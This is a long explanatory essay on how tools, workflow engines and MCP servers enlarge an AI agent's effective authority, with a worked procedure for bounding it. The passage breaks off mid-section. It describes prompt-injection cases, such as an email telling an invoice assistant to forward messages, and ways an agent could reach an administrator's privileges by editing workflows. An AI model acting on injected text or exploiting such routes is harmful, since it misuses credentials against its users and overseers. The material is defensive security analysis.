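# How tools, workflow engines and orchestration layers enlarge an AI agent's authority, and how to limit it

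## How an AI agent comes to hold authority

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop. The model proposes an action, ordinary software carries it out and returns the result, and the model may then propose another action. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who wants to find mentions of an event in recent emails and save a summary of what happened in a text file. The agent does this by calling functions for email search, message retrieval and local storage. Each of these functions is a tool that reaches a system outside the model.

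In computer security, a program's authority is everything it can cause to happen, either directly or through other programs that act on its requests. An AI agent's authority is often much larger than it appears from its list of tools, because the systems behind those tools may have their own credentials and trigger further actions. Limiting that authority requires knowing how the agent got it.

### One tool call, from output to effect

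A language model only produces output. It cannot open a network connection or log in to a database without the software around it, usually called the runtime or host. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) describes an arrangement in which the runtime gives the model a definition of each tool, the model emits a structured call, the runtime executes it, and the result may influence the model's later output.

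Suppose a company has an invoice assistant, an agent that reads suppliers' mail and looks up their orders. A supplier writes about order 4471. A single lookup then goes like this:

1. The model emits a short structured request, with the name of a tool (query_orders) and one argument (4471).
2. The runtime finds the code for that tool and attaches a credential from its own configuration, for instance an access token, a string that a service accepts as proof that the sender may make certain requests.
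3. The order system checks the token, finds it valid and runs the query.
4. The runtime puts the answer into the model's input, and the loop continues.

In this arrangement, the token never appears in anything the model reads or writes, but the model's output still determines whether a query runs, when, and on which order. Keeping the token out of the model's input protects it against theft, since a model cannot print a string it never received, but does little to prevent misuse. If the same tool can also cancel orders and the model requests cancellation of order 4471, the runtime attaches the same token and the order system accepts it.

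Surapani and colleagues point out that the person who asked for the task, the model that chose the action, the runtime that holds the credential and the service that receives the request can all be different entities. They distinguish authentication, which establishes who sent a request, from authorization, which determines whether that sender may take a particular action for this person and this task. A valid token authenticates the sender, but people can easily mistake it for proof that the action is authorized.

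### Four places where software adds access

The order lookup used an API (application programming interface), the set of requests that a service accepts from other programs. The agent's access comes from the token that the runtime attaches to the request. For example, an email provider's API sends a message if the request carries a token that permits sending. API calls are the easiest case to reason about because each one usually has a single, immediate effect.

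A workflow engine is software that runs stored sequences of steps across several services, usually with credentials it stores itself. An agent may send the engine only the name of a workflow, such as "add supplier", and the supplier's details. The engine then creates a record in the accounting system, opens a shared folder and sends a welcome message. For each step, it uses a saved credential that the agent's runtime never had.

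An orchestration layer starts, schedules and connects jobs, services or other agents. If an agent asks for the nightly sales report to run now, the layer starts the reporting job under the job's own account, which may be able to read the whole sales database. Starting another agent can also add access. Surapani and colleagues note that sub-agents may have separate memories and independent credentials.

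The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a widely used standard that lets agents discover and call tools offered by programs called servers. A developer might run an MCP server with a file-search tool on a laptop and connect an agent to it. The server runs under the developer's account, so unless someone has restricted it, it can open any file the developer can, regardless of the tool's description. Surapani and colleagues cite a study of public MCP repositories that counted 177,436 agent tools from November 2024 to February 2026, a growing share of which act on systems. They also cite Bühler and colleagues, who found that MCP servers frequently run with broad access to the host machine.

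These layers stack. An MCP server can offer a tool that starts a workflow, and the workflow can call half a dozen APIs, but the agent's tool list shows only one entry.

### Permission and authority

The terms for this situation come from research on capability security, an approach to access control that treats the right to use a thing as an object one program can pass to another. *Robust Composition* (Miller, 2006) distinguishes permission from authority. A program has permission to perform an operation if the access-control system lets it do so directly. It has authority if it can cause the operation's effect by any permitted route.

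In Miller's example, a program called Alice has permission to write to /etc/passwd, the file where Unix systems list their user accounts. A second program, Bob, does not, but he has permission to talk to Alice, and she writes any text he asks her to into the file. Bob therefore has authority to write to the file. His authority depends on both the structure of permissions and Alice's behaviour. If Alice refused his requests, Bob would lose that authority even though no permissions had changed.

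The invoice assistant is in the same position as Bob. It has no permission to pay a supplier, and the payment system would reject its token. But it has permission to start a workflow, the workflow engine has permission to pay, and the workflow pays whatever amount the request contains. The assistant therefore has authority to pay suppliers. An administrator who checks the payment system's access list will not find the assistant there, and may well conclude that it cannot move money.

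Miller adapted the distinction from work by Bishop and Snyder in 1979 on how information moves through a protection system, and Drossopoulou, Noble and colleagues (2016), in *Permission and Authority Revisited*, later proposed formal definitions. The thesis itself already contains a small piece of set theory that is useful to anyone who has to review an agent's access. Write CP for the current permissions in a system, EP for the permissions that programs will eventually hold, and EA for eventual authority. Then

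CP ⊆ EP ⊆ EA.

A review that stops at current permissions looks at the smallest of these sets, and an absence from CP does not rule out a presence in EA. Nobody can in general calculate EA, because it depends on what every program will do. One can, however, calculate larger sets that are sure to contain it:

EA ⊆ BA ⊆ TA.

The reviewer finds TA, the bound from topology alone, by following every permission from program to program and assuming that each program might do anything it is able to do. BA is tighter because it accounts for the known behaviour of some of those programs. Any effect missing from TA or BA is also missing from EA. TA is easy to compute, but a reviewer who relies on it will reject many harmless arrangements. Miller regards BA as the smallest set on his list that is both safe and tractable.

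For the invoice assistant, TA includes payments to anybody, because the assistant can reach the engine and the engine can reach the payment system. Suppose a reviewer reads the workflow and finds that it only drafts a payment batch, which a person must release. If the assistant also cannot edit the workflow or start a different one, BA no longer includes payment. Miller's analysis covers only overt channels, not covert or side channels.

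### Least privilege, and two ways to read it

Most advice on agent access appeals to the principle of least privilege. Saltzer and Schroeder (1975), in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, list it among eight design principles for protection mechanisms: every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Their main reason is that this limits the damage from an accident or error. They add that it minimizes interactions among privileged programs, so there are fewer programs to audit when someone suspects misuse of a privilege.

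Two other principles on the list also matter for agents. Under fail-safe defaults, a program has no access until something grants it. Under complete mediation, the system checks every access to every object, and designers should be sceptical of proposals to save time by remembering an earlier check. Saltzer and Schroeder thought the principles served best as warnings rather than absolute rules, so a violation is a reason to look at the design again.

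Miller observed that it is unclear whether "least privilege" means least permission or least authority, and that the difference is enormous. An invoice assistant that is only permitted to start workflows has very little permission, but it has far too much authority if the engine behind it can pay suppliers, change their bank details and delete records. Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 paper does not resolve the ambiguity, because it concentrates on direct access. They acknowledged this as perhaps the chief defect of their approach, since they saw no conceptual reason to treat direct and indirect access differently. Least authority has to be the standard for an agent that works through other systems, because the damage a mistake can do depends on the actions that result and hardly at all on which program held the credential.

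### The compiler that overwrote the billing file

Indirect access creates a second problem, concerning whose access a program uses when it acts. The classic account is *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988), which Hardy calls a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

Tymshare kept a compiler in a directory named SYSX. The compiler recorded statistics about its own use in a file there, so the staff had given it a licence to write files in that directory, which also held the company's billing information. Users who ran the compiler could name a file to receive debugging output, and one day a user named the billing file. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had a licence for SYSX, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records. The compiler was a confused deputy because it used its own authority to write a file on behalf of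 a user who had no right to write it.

Hardy considers the obvious repairs and finds a problem with each. The compiler could refuse names in other directories, but users had good reasons to send output there. It could refuse the billing file by name, but SYSX held other sensitive files, and somebody would have to revise the compiler whenever a new one arrived. Hardy also notes that the code that wrote the debugging output was correct when it was written and became wrong when the staff added the licence. The same can happen when someone gives a working agent another credential.

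Hardy argued that the compiler ran with "authority stemming from two sources", the user and the licence, and could not specify which one a given request relied on. Tymshare added a system call that let a program choose between its two authorities, but some applications soon needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are unforgeable references that each identify a file and authorise the holder to use it. The user would give the compiler a capability for the output file, the compiler would hold another for the statistics file, and it would use the matching capability for each write.

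The condition that caused the compiler's error is usually called ambient authority, though Hardy's paper does not use the term. A program has ambient authority when its access applies to every request it makes, without the request specifying which grant it relies on. Many agents work this way. If a runtime attaches one mailbox token to every mail request, the mail service receives identical credentials for a reply the user wanted and a forwarded message nobody wanted.

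### What changes when a model chooses the calls

A company could also process invoices with a fixed script, which would hold credentials too. But the script's programmer writes the sequence of calls beforehand, so a reviewer can read them all before it runs. Christodorescu and colleagues compare agents with phone apps. An Android developer builds an app for a set purpose and chooses its permissions from a standard list, and anyone with the code can check whether the app needs them. An agent has "no fixed program to analyze", because the model in effect composes a new program for each task.

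In one example, a user asks a browser agent to post a comment saying the job is done on issue 745 in GitLab, a site where programmers track their work. For this task, the agent should be able to open that issue and write in its comment box, but do nothing else in GitLab or the user's browser session. Nobody could have written that policy before the user typed the request. When the user then asks for a summary of the same issue, the agent needs different access, and by then the model's input already contains text from a web page that strangers can edit.

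Miller's tighter bound, BA, requires knowledge of how programs behave. A reviewer can get that knowledge for a workflow by reading it, but has only statistics for the model itself. Christodorescu and colleagues illustrate the problem with a guard that correctly denies unauthorised access 99% of the time, since an attacker can look for the remaining 1%. The cautious way to bound an agent's authority is therefore to rely on the behaviour of the fixed software around the model and to assume that the model may emit any request its tools accept.

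The stronger reason for that assumption is that other people can influence which requests the model emits. If models only made random errors, the assumption would be too pessimistic. Prompt injection happens when the agent reads material containing text that the model follows as an instruction. A supplier's email might contain, below the invoice, a line telling the assistant to forward the last ten messages to an outside address. The runtime adds the email to the same input that holds the user's request, and the model may act on either. Surapani and colleagues note that the agent needs access to the inbox, which is also a source of hostile instructions. They describe prompt injection as a variant of the confused deputy, in which the agent uses the human user's authority to act on untrusted content.

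The comparison with Hardy's compiler is a good one, but it makes the agent look safer than it is. The compiler took one file name from its user, in a known place, and its code kept that name separate from everything else. Given two capabilities, the code would have paired each with the right output every time. An agent's outside text can be anything and can affect any later call, and the model that reads this text also chooses among the tools. Capabilities would still reduce what a misled agent can reach, but they would not make the model's choice among them reliable.

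Developers also cannot simply forbid outside text from affecting what an agent does. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that an agent can learn to use a tool only if the tool's documentation changes its behaviour, and that MCP tool descriptions are instructions from outside. An agent that reads issue 745, finds that it depends on another issue and summarises both has also adjusted its task because of something it read, and the user probably welcomes the change. The researchers distinguish this from an attack by where the text came from and how far it changed the task. They compare the problem to web pages that load third-party code, which browsers contain with sandboxes and with rules that depend on the code's source. They argue that current agents have no dependable counterpart to either.

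### Excessive agency

The best-known practical checklist for these problems comes from OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, a non-profit body that publishes ranked lists of software risks. OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* defines excessive agency as the vulnerability that enables damaging actions when a model's output is unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated, whatever the cause. Prompt injection is one trigger. A plain error by a weak model is another. OWASP traces the vulnerability to one or more of three root causes:

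- Excessive functionality: the agent has tools, or functions within a tool, that the task does not need. A developer wants an agent to read documents and picks a ready-made extension that can also modify and delete them.
- Excessive permissions: the tool has more access to the system behind it than the task needs. An extension that only reads data logs in to the database with an account that can also insert, update and delete.
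- Excessive autonomy: high-impact actions go ahead without independent approval. An extension deletes a user's documents and no one has to confirm.

OWASP gives the example of an assistant that summarises a person's email using an extension that can also send messages. A malicious message leads the assistant to search the inbox for sensitive information and forward it to the attacker. Any of three remedies would stop the forwarding, each by addressing a different root cause: an extension that can only read mail, a login with a read-only scope (the operations a token is valid for), or a rule that the user must press "send" on every draft.

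OWASP (2026) has since published a new edition of the whole list, dated August 3, 2026. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, excessive agency rose from sixth place to third. MITRE, which maintains a standard catalogue of software weaknesses, lists the 2025 term as another name for an old entry on programs that run with more privilege than they need. That entry mentions functionality and permissions but not autonomy, which makes sense because an agent can have exactly the access its task requires and still use it at the wrong moment.

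OWASP's questions are harder to answer for a tool that starts a workflow than for one that acts on a single system. Such a tool can have a single function and a token that can only start workflows. A reviewer who looks only at the tool and its token will then find neither excess functionality nor excess permissions, even if the workflow pays suppliers.

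## Listing everything an agent can cause to happen

To judge a tool that starts workflows, a reviewer needs a list of the agent's own tools and every system they reach.

The unit used in the list affects how much authority it shows. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) counts an agent's "effective authority" in pairs of an operation and a resource. In its example, a coding assistant connects to GitHub, a site that hosts code, with an older type of access token that covers every repository its user can access. The token gives the assistant about 40 tools, 16 of which can write. To summarise the open issues of one repository, the assistant needs two read-only tools on that repository. If the user has 50 repositories, the assistant has roughly 2,000 pairs of tool and repository and needs only two of them.

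### The procedure

1. Write down each operation the agent can call and the resource it acts on. A mail tool that reads, sends and deletes takes up three lines.
2. For each line, find out what else starts when the operation happens. This could be a stored workflow, a scheduled job or another agent that reads what this one wrote.
3. For each line that reads something, check whether the material could contain a credential, such as a key in a configuration file or a password in a message. Add every operation the credential opens.
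4. Treat the new lines as if the agent could call them itself, and repeat steps 2 and 3 until a pass adds nothing.

In set notation, let S₀ be the operations the agent can call directly. For any set S, let T(S) be the operations that members of S can start, and C(S) the operations opened by credentials that members of S can read. Then

Sₙ₊₁ = Sₙ ∪ T(Sₙ) ∪ C(Sₙ),

and the reviewer stops as soon as Sₙ₊₁ = Sₙ. Such a set is a fixed point, because applying the rule again gives the same set. The set never shrinks, so if there are finitely many operations to add, the process must end. The result is Miller's topological bound, TA, and striking out effects that the workflows cannot have brings it closer to his tighter bound, BA.

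Step 2 follows two kinds of connection, which Surapani and colleagues draw as separate graphs. The first graph records who passed authority to whom. For example, a workflow engine acts for the agent because somebody allowed the agent to send it requests. The second records where information can flow. A nightly job may act on a file the agent wrote, even though nobody gave the agent authority over that job. These information flows are easy to miss because they appear in the settings of the program that reads the file, not in the agent's configuration.

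GitHub's automation service runs workflows when something happens in a repository, such as a new issue or a comment. Koishybayev, Nahapetyan and colleagues (2022) found in *Characterizing the Security of Github CI Workflows* that these workflows could by default write to the repository's code, even when a comment had started them. One plug-in, which turned issues into blog posts, had a flaw that let the text of an issue run as a command. In a repository that used this plug-in with the default access, an agent with permission only to open issues would therefore have had authority to change the code.

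The next passes would have added more to the list. Koishybayev and colleagues found that every step in a job could read all the secrets passed to that job, including those meant for other steps. They counted about 4,500 outside plug-ins that received secrets directly and 5,700 that could read them indirectly. They also built a plug-in that used a workflow's write access to add a new workflow. GitHub told them the shared access to secrets was intentional at the time and that it planned to restrict it.

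### The invoice assistant, counted in full

In this invented example, a company's invoice assistant has four tools: read_mail, send_mail, query_orders and run_workflow. Its task requires four operations: reading invoice mail, looking up an order, drafting a payment batch and replying to the supplier.

The first three tools perform one operation each. The fourth, run_workflow, runs any workflow in the company's workflow engine, given its name and inputs. The engine has 12 stored connections, which are saved credentials that let workflows use a service without asking for access again. Each connection permits eight operations. The payment system connection, for example, lets workflows list, draft, edit, approve, release, cancel and export batches, and refund a payment. Together, the company's workflows use all 96 operations.

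One of these operations creates a supplier record in the accounting system. Each new record triggers a workflow inside that system that registers the supplier's bank account as a payee. The engine has no connection for registering payees, so this operation is not among the 96.

| Pass | What the reviewer adds | New operations | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Read mail, send mail, query an order | 3 | 3 |
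| 1 | 12 stored connections with 8 operations each | 96 | 99 |
| 2 | Registration of a bank payee | 1 | 100 |
| 3 | Nothing | 0 | 100 |

The assistant can cause 100 operations, but its task needs only four. It calls three of them directly and needs the engine only to draft a payment batch. The task doesn't need the other 95 engine operations or the payee registration. The tool run_workflow isn't listed separately because starting a workflow has no effect here beyond the workflow's steps.

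The credential step adds nothing only because the example assumes that no message or order record contains a usable password or key. That assumption is less safe for a real mailbox. If an account sends its password resets there, an agent that can read the mail may be able to take over the account, so everything the account can do belongs on the list.

The total also depends on whether the assistant can change the company's workflows. If the workflows used only 30 of the 96 operations, and the assistant could neither edit them nor alter their steps through their inputs, a reviewer could list only those 30. If the assistant could do either, the reviewer would have to list all 96.

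Counting the actions an agent can cause gives them all equal weight, so exporting a list of batches adds as much to the total as registering a stranger's bank account. Registering a payee is also much more dangerous here because the agent can use "release batch" as well. The reviewer still has to read the listed actions and judge them.

### Why the exact answer is out of reach

Miller's point that nobody can calculate eventual authority in general has a precise forerunner in a 1976 proof by Michael Harrison, Walter Ruzzo and Jeffrey Ullman. They studied a simple model of protection in operating systems, in which a table records the rights that each user or program has over each object. A fixed set of commands can change the table. Each checks that certain rights are present, then adds or removes rights, or creates or deletes rows and columns. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman proved that no algorithm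 can determine, for every such system and starting table, whether some sequence of commands can put a particular right in a cell that lacked it.

The proof makes the table imitate a computer. Rows stand for cells of memory, the rights in them stand for the contents, and each command carries out one step of a program. The commands can be written so that the right in question appears exactly when the program halts. An algorithm that could always predict whether the right will appear could then also predict whether any given program halts, which Alan Turing had shown to be impossible. The proof depends on commands that can create rows without limit, because the program may need ever more memory. If no command can create anything, the table has finitely many possible states, and a computer can in principle search them all. The three also found an algorithm for systems in which each command makes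 only a single change.

*A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) cites the result as showing that the question is generally difficult to decide without restricting the protection system. The listing procedure restricts it in two ways. It uses a fixed catalogue of operations, so no new ones appear during the review. It also ignores conditions and removals, so an operation that enters the set stays there, even if the workflow behind it runs only at the end of the financial year. The resulting list is often too long.

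A reviewer can account for workflows an agent has not yet written by listing every operation of every connection stored in the workflow engine. The list covers any workflow that acts only through those connections, because such a workflow can do no more than the connections permit. It is not enough if the agent can also add connections or install new tool servers. In that case, the reviewer should either remove that ability or treat the agent's authority as unbounded.

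Catalogues also become incomplete when the servers an agent uses gain permissions. *MCP-38* (2026), a taxonomy of threats to systems that use MCP, describes a server that starts with read-only access to GitHub repositories, gains write access for a new feature and keeps it after the developers drop the feature. In another scenario, a shared server uses its accumulated permissions to handle a request from a low-privilege client.

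Even a current list may have gaps. Parkinson and colleagues concede that a system for issuing credentials can measure only the authority it has issued, while tools may contain other credentials and servers may keep old tokens. They consider how to account soundly for authority an open research question. A reviewer's fixed point is therefore an upper bound on the agent's authority only if the reviewer has found every connection.

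### Parisel's least autonomy

Parisel's paper, a single-author preprint dated July 14, 2026, applies a similar analysis to a company with many agents. He argues that least privilege is not enough for these agents because one agent can affect what another does. He proposes adding least autonomy, which he builds from a measure of distance, a graph of influence between agents and a set of limits.

To measure distance, Parisel arranges the company's systems as a tree. The root has depth 0, divisions and departments branch off below it, and individual resources are the leaves. For two different resources, let D be the depth of the lowest branch that contains both. Their base distance is 2^−(2D+1), so each extra level of depth divides it by four. He multiplies this by a factor between 1 and 2, set by the more sensitive of the two resources, and calls the result the blast radius. Because the factor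 never exceeds 2, it can reorder pairs that meet at the same depth but cannot make a pair within one department look further apart than a pair from different departments.

In his example company, wire transfers belong to Finance and the software release manifest belongs to Engineering. The smallest unit containing both departments is the Operations division, at depth 1, so the base distance is 2^−3 = 0.125. Multiplying by the sensitivity factor of 1.75 gives a blast radius of 0.21875. Two equally sensitive resources held by different teams within Finance would be only about 0.055 apart.

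The influence graph has an arrow from agent U to agent V if U can write something that V can read, or if the two can communicate directly. Parisel keeps the arrow only if the potential span is large enough. For a shared resource, this span is the greatest distance between anything U can write and anything V can read, which he compares with a threshold θ that the company chooses. An agent's effective autonomy is its own actions plus those of every agent it can reach by following arrows.

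One agent can write to wire transfers and an authorisation queue, both in Finance. A second agent can read that queue and the release manifest. The first agent's own actions have a span of about 0.055. The span rises to 0.21875 when it includes the second agent's actions, which the first agent can influence through the queue.

A system satisfies least autonomy if no agent's effective autonomy exceeds a set budget, the company has authorised every arrow, and the agents cannot combine in certain prohibited ways. Checking this is feasible because the catalogue of actions is finite. With n agents and at most m actions each, computing the potentials takes at most n(n−1)m² comparisons. For 50 agents with 20 actions each, that is at most 980,000 comparisons, which a computer can do quickly.

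The theory has some awkward results for the invoice assistant. Its distance measure ignores the type of operation, so the distance between drafting a payment batch and releasing it is zero, although that difference matters most in the example. Parisel acknowledges this limitation. The nodes of his graph are agents, so the workflow engine's operations count towards the assistant's effective autonomy only if the analyst enters the engine as an agent.

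The threshold also excludes some real influence. In Parisel's example, one agent writes a release decision that another reads, but the span is only about 0.014, so no arrow appears. With a threshold above zero, effective autonomy can therefore be smaller than what an agent can cause. At θ = 0, an arrow appears whenever one agent writes something that another reads. Effective autonomy then becomes the same kind of fixed point as in the listing procedure, except that each step adds another agent's whole set of actions.

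### Whether least privilege already covers the case

Parisel's argument against least privilege depends on reading it as a rule about direct permissions on resources, as he does when he compares the two principles. On that reading he is right, because someone who checks permissions one at a time will find nothing wrong with an agent that is allowed to write to a queue.

One reply draws on Miller's distinction between permission and authority. If least privilege means least authority, the principle already covers indirect influence, so an agent should not be able to cause an effect through the queue unless its task calls for it. Parkinson and colleagues take this view in practice, since they include indirect effects in effective authority and still describe their aim as least privilege. The reply seems correct for effective autonomy, which is a way to estimate authority and does not need a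 new principle.

Least authority does not cover everything in Parisel's proposal, because it lets an agent have all the authority its task requires, however much that is. In Parisel's example, one agent writes audit evidence and reads legal holds, which are 0.875 apart. If its task needs both, the agent satisfies least authority but exceeds his budget of 0.5. Two agents can also each have exactly the authority they need while one approves what the other carries out. Saltzer and Schroeder addressed that concern with separation of privilege, another of their eight principles. Parisel's case is therefore strongest against companies that rely on least privilege alone, and weak against the principle itself.

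Nobody yet knows whether Parisel's measurements would help a real reviewer. The company in the paper is invented, there is no field trial, and he leaves the choice of thresholds and the precision of the results to future work. A company would also have to build and maintain the resource tree, the sensitivity labels and the list of authorised arrows. A plain listing needs much of the same inventory, but no weights.

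### How much access goes unused

Excess permissions are easier to measure than excess authority, because logs record which permissions an account has used. A widely repeated figure is that only 1% of the cloud permissions granted to accounts are used. Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of Cloud Permissions Are Actively Used* traces it to Microsoft's 2023 report on cloud permissions, which covered the accounts of both people and programs. Microsoft's *2024 State of Multicloud Security Risk Report* (2024) put the share at 2%, based on 209 million identities in its customers' clouds. Microsoft had a commercial interest in the finding. In the post announcing the 2023 report, Simons (2023), a Microsoft vice president, also promoted the company's permissions-management product.

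Inactive accounts hold some of the unused permissions. Microsoft's *State of Cloud Permissions Risks Report* finds that workload identities, the accounts that programs use, use less than 5% of their granted permissions on average, and it classes more than 80% of these accounts as inactive. Inactive accounts use none of their permissions, so active ones use a larger share than the average suggests.

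Oso's *Least Privilege Research Report 2026* (2026), a newer report that also comes from a vendor, found that 2.4 million human workers used 4% of their 3.6 billion permissions over 90 days. On average, each worker had 1,500 permissions and used about 60. An agent that runs with a worker's full access would receive all 1,500. An unused permission can still be necessary, since someone may need permission to restore a backup and go years without using it.

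Koishybayev and colleagues examined 447,238 GitHub workflows in 213,854 repositories and called 99.8% of them over-privileged. That percentage appears to be the share that had not set the permissions field and so ran with GitHub's default, which allowed reading and writing. About 900 workflows had set the field, and 62% of those had chosen read-only access. The researchers assumed that workflows should rarely be able to change code, and did not compare each workflow's access with what it needed.

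Their sample makes that view harder to apply. To find repositories that used workflows, they looked for activity by GitHub's automation account up to July 2021. This method favours workflows that change something in the repository, and some of those presumably needed write access. *Automatic Security Assessment of GitHub Actions Workflows* (2022) found a lower share in a different sample, where 62% of 131,168 workflows declared no permissions and ran with the default. Both results show that many developers leave a default alone, which is a good argument for narrow defaults, but neither supports the claim that almost every workflow has more access than it needs.

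*We Urgently Need Privilege Management in MCP* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) scanned the source code of 2,562 MCP server applications from an online marketplace. Of these, 1,438 contained calls that use the network, 1,237 contained calls that use system resources (for example, to start another program), and 613 contained file operations. These counts show what the servers' code can do if nothing outside it blocks the calls. They don't show how many servers have more access than they need, since a server that fetches web pages has to use the network.

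Li and colleagues' data also suggest that popular servers are more likely to use system resources. About 45% of servers with ten or fewer GitHub stars use them, compared with 43 of the 47 that have between 1,001 and 10,000 stars. The paper concludes instead that less popular servers carry more risk, because those with ten or fewer stars account for 1,837 of the calls it counted. But the totals for all popularity bands add up to 2,562, the number of applications, so they seem to count servers rather than calls. Popular projects may use more resources because they contain more code, but a reviewer should not take popularity as a sign that a server can do little.

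System calls deserve particular attention because a server that can start other programs may be able to do anything its account can do on that machine. One server in the study publishes blog posts by running commands in a code repository. Li and colleagues found that it did not sanitize its input, so a malicious operator could inject other commands and reach the repository's code and credentials. Unless a sandbox confines such a server, the list should include everything its account can do, even if its only advertised tool publishes a post.

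## Workflow engines and orchestration platforms that hold credentials

The invoice assistant can cause 100 operations, 97 of them through a single tool, run_workflow. The access the agent gains from the engine's stored credentials depends on whose account a run uses, which inputs the agent can choose, and whether the agent can change the workflow's steps.

### From the agent's request to the effects

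n8n is a popular workflow automation platform. Its built-in MCP server lets agents find workflows, start them and, since version 2.13.0, build and edit them. Going by n8n's *MCP server tools reference*, a run proceeds as follows:

1. The agent calls execute_workflow with the workflow's identifier and any inputs, which can be a chat message, the fields of a form or the parts of a web request. It also chooses a mode. Production mode runs the published version, and manual mode runs the current draft.
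2. The engine starts the workflow at its trigger, the step that responds to an event such as a submitted form. If several triggers could apply, the agent must name one.
3. n8n returns an execution ID, which identifies the run, without waiting for the run to finish.
4. At each step that needs an outside service, the engine takes the stored connection for that service and attaches its credential to the request. The service sees the account behind the connection.
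5. The service carries out the request, which may set off further actions there.
6. The agent can use the execution ID to ask how the run ended and to fetch the data it produced.

If the invoice assistant starts a workflow that drafts a payment batch, the payment system may record only a request from the finance team's account. An investigator will need the workflow engine's log to find out which agent started the workflow. The engine's early reply can also mislead the agent, because it confirms only that the workflow has started. If the agent sees no batch yet and tries again, it may create two.

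Reviewers should also check what data a workflow returns. An agent with no direct access to the payroll system can still read the payroll if it can start a workflow that reads it and then fetch the full results.

n8n removes the secret part of each credential from the workflow details that it gives an agent. It leaves an identifier and a name, so that the agent can reuse the credential in another workflow.

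### Whose access a run uses

An engine can have several rules for choosing the account behind a run. Elastic's *Workflow authorization* gives the rules for workflows in Kibana, the interface to Elastic's search and monitoring software. By default, the account depends on what starts the run:

| What starts the run | Whose privileges the run uses |
|---|---|
| A user, by hand or through the API | That user |
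| A schedule | The user who last saved the workflow |
| An alert | The user who last saved the alert rule |
| An event, such as a new comment | The user whose action caused the event |

An administrator can instead assign the workflow a service account, which belongs to a program rather than a person. Every run then uses that account, whoever started it. Under either arrangement, steps that reach other companies' systems log in with credentials stored in a connector. Without a service account, a user who starts such a workflow by hand therefore acts with their own privileges inside Elastic's software and with the connector's privileges outside it.

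Stored access can also outlast the account it came from. Elastic warns that if a company deactivates the user who saved a scheduled workflow, the stored key keeps working with the privileges it captured. To change this, someone has to save the workflow again as a different user, or switch it off and on.

Microsoft's *Share by using the run-only option* uses two example users, Dave and Julie, to explain how a shared flow (Microsoft's word for a workflow) can use either its owner's accounts or the caller's. Dave lets Julie run his flow but not change it. By default, Julie must supply her own connection to each service, so the flow can do only what her accounts can do. If Dave lets the flow use his connections instead, it can take actions that Julie could not take herself, such as posting in a Teams channel she does not belong to.

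Microsoft presents this as a useful feature, and it often is. It can also make the engine a confused deputy, like Hardy's compiler, when the caller chooses the target and the owner's access reaches it. If Dave's flow posts a fixed message in a fixed channel, he has decided in advance what his account will do for Julie. But if Julie can enter the channel name, the flow can post wherever Dave can, and Teams can't tell that she chose the channel. When the caller is an agent, its choice may come from a stranger's email.

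Let W be the operations that a workflow's steps can attempt for some choice of inputs. Let O be the operations that the owner's connections permit, and K those that the caller's own accounts permit. The operations a run can perform directly are then

W ∩ O under the owner's connections, and

W ∩ K under the caller's.

The caller's own permissions don't affect what the workflow can do with the credentials it holds, so a caller with no access of its own gets as much from the workflow as an administrator would.

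Running a workflow as the caller is safer when the workflow is broad and the caller has little access, but it can give an agent more authority when the workflow is narrow. Suppose a workflow can only draft a payment batch. The invoice assistant needs no account in the payment system if the workflow runs under its owner's connection. If it runs under the assistant's own connection instead, someone must give the assistant permission to draft batches, and the assistant may find a way to use that permission outside the workflow, where the workflow's checks don't apply.

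Running a workflow with the caller's privileges also doesn't protect the caller from whoever wrote the steps. Under Elastic's default rule, a workflow that starts with each new comment runs with the commenter's privileges. Someone who can edit that workflow can add steps that run with the access of anyone who comments. An agent with editing rights could therefore use an administrator's privileges by adding steps and waiting for the administrator to comment.

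### Starting a workflow, choosing its inputs and writing its steps

"Access to workflows" can mean permission to start one published workflow with fixed steps and no inputs. An agent with that permission controls only whether and when the workflow runs. It could still cause harm by running an expensive job a thousand times, but a reviewer can read the steps and know what each run will attempt.

Letting the agent choose parameters makes W larger, by an amount that depends on the field. An order number field limits the agent to a known set of records, while a bank account number field lets it select anyone with a bank account. Free text that the workflow inserts into a database query or a command enlarges W the most. n8n's tool accepts arbitrary fields and values for a form or web request, so the workflow has to check them itself.

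An agent that can create or edit workflows can add a step for almost any operation that a connection permits, so the existing workflows no longer limit what it can do. The agent effectively holds every connection its account can use in the engine, even though it never sees a password.

n8n's rules for sharing make this concrete. As n8n's *Share credentials securely* explains, people who receive a credential in the "Can use" role can run and publish workflows with it, but cannot see or edit its details. For someone who writes workflows, this hides the secret and leaves most of the power. If the credential lets its holder release payments, they can write a workflow that releases payments.

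Sharing a workflow can also let others use its credentials. According to n8n's *Share with others*, editors of a shared workflow can use every credential in it, including those that nobody has shared with them. n8n limits this by stopping editors from changing the steps that use unshared credentials, but they can still change the other steps. For example, an editor who can't change a payment step could still change the earlier step that supplies the amount.

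In n8n, having a person control publication isn't enough to limit an agent that can edit drafts, because manual mode runs the draft. The tool for testing workflows is safer because it substitutes made-up data at steps that use credentials. But it runs other steps normally, including those that execute commands on the machine or write files, so even an agent that can only test workflows may be able to do damage.

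n8n does let an administrator keep these grants apart. Someone must enable each workflow for MCP before an agent can run or change it, and a client that connects through OAuth, a standard for delegating access, gets only the permissions its user approved. A client might be able to read workflows but not create or run them. Several details weaken the separation:

- The list of enabled workflows applies to every connected client. A user who connects two agents cannot enable the payment workflow for one and withhold it from the other, so a company that needs this should give each agent its own n8n account.
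- The search tool shows a preview of every workflow the user may view, whether or not anyone has enabled it.
- An administrator can have n8n enable every new workflow automatically. The setting is off by default and should stay off where workflows hold sensitive connections.

### Job tokens and service accounts

Continuous-integration systems build and test code when programmers change it. Container orchestrators start programs on a company's servers and keep them running. Both supply credentials to jobs that other people or programs define, so an agent that can write a job may get access that nobody specifically granted it.

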